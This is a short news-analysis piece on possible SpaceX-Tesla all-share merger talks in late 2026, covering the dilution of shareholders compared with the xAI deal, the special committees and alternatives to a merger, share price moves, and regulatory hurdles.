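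SpaceX and Tesla are discussing an all-share deal, which would dilute SpaceX's shareholders far more than the xAI merger did. In early December the stock market valued SpaceX at $1.9 trillion and Tesla at $1.7 trillion. If they merged at those values, SpaceX's shareholders would give up 47% of the combined company, compared with 20% in the xAI merger.

The terms have already become worse for SpaceX's shareholders. Since SpaceX's October results, Tesla's shares have risen about 15% and SpaceX's have fallen about 6%. At October's prices, SpaceX's shareholders would have given up only about 42%. Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* reports concern that they could pay too much. The change in prices may partly reflect that concern, since investors who expect SpaceX to overpay have a reason to buy Tesla and sell SpaceX.

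The committees can recommend licensing, joint ventures or supply agreements instead of a full merger, International Business Times reports. Marcus proposed similar arrangements for xAI. The companies already develop chips together in a venture called Terafab. Filings from early November described SpaceX's committee as still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026).

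By 3 December the talks had become "heated negotiations" aimed at an announcement before Christmas, CNBC reported. At Tesla's annual meeting that day, Denholm told shareholders that the committees were making progress but had not reached agreement and might never do so. SpaceX's shares fell about 5% the next day, to below their listing price. A general fall in AI shares contributed, as did the approach of 8 December, when early shareholders may sell up to 798 million more shares.

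Regulators would still have to approve a signed agreement, and they are likely to look closely at Tesla's factories in China and SpaceX's American defence contracts. Bloomberg's sources had allowed for a delay until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026). Neither company has published an exchange ratio.
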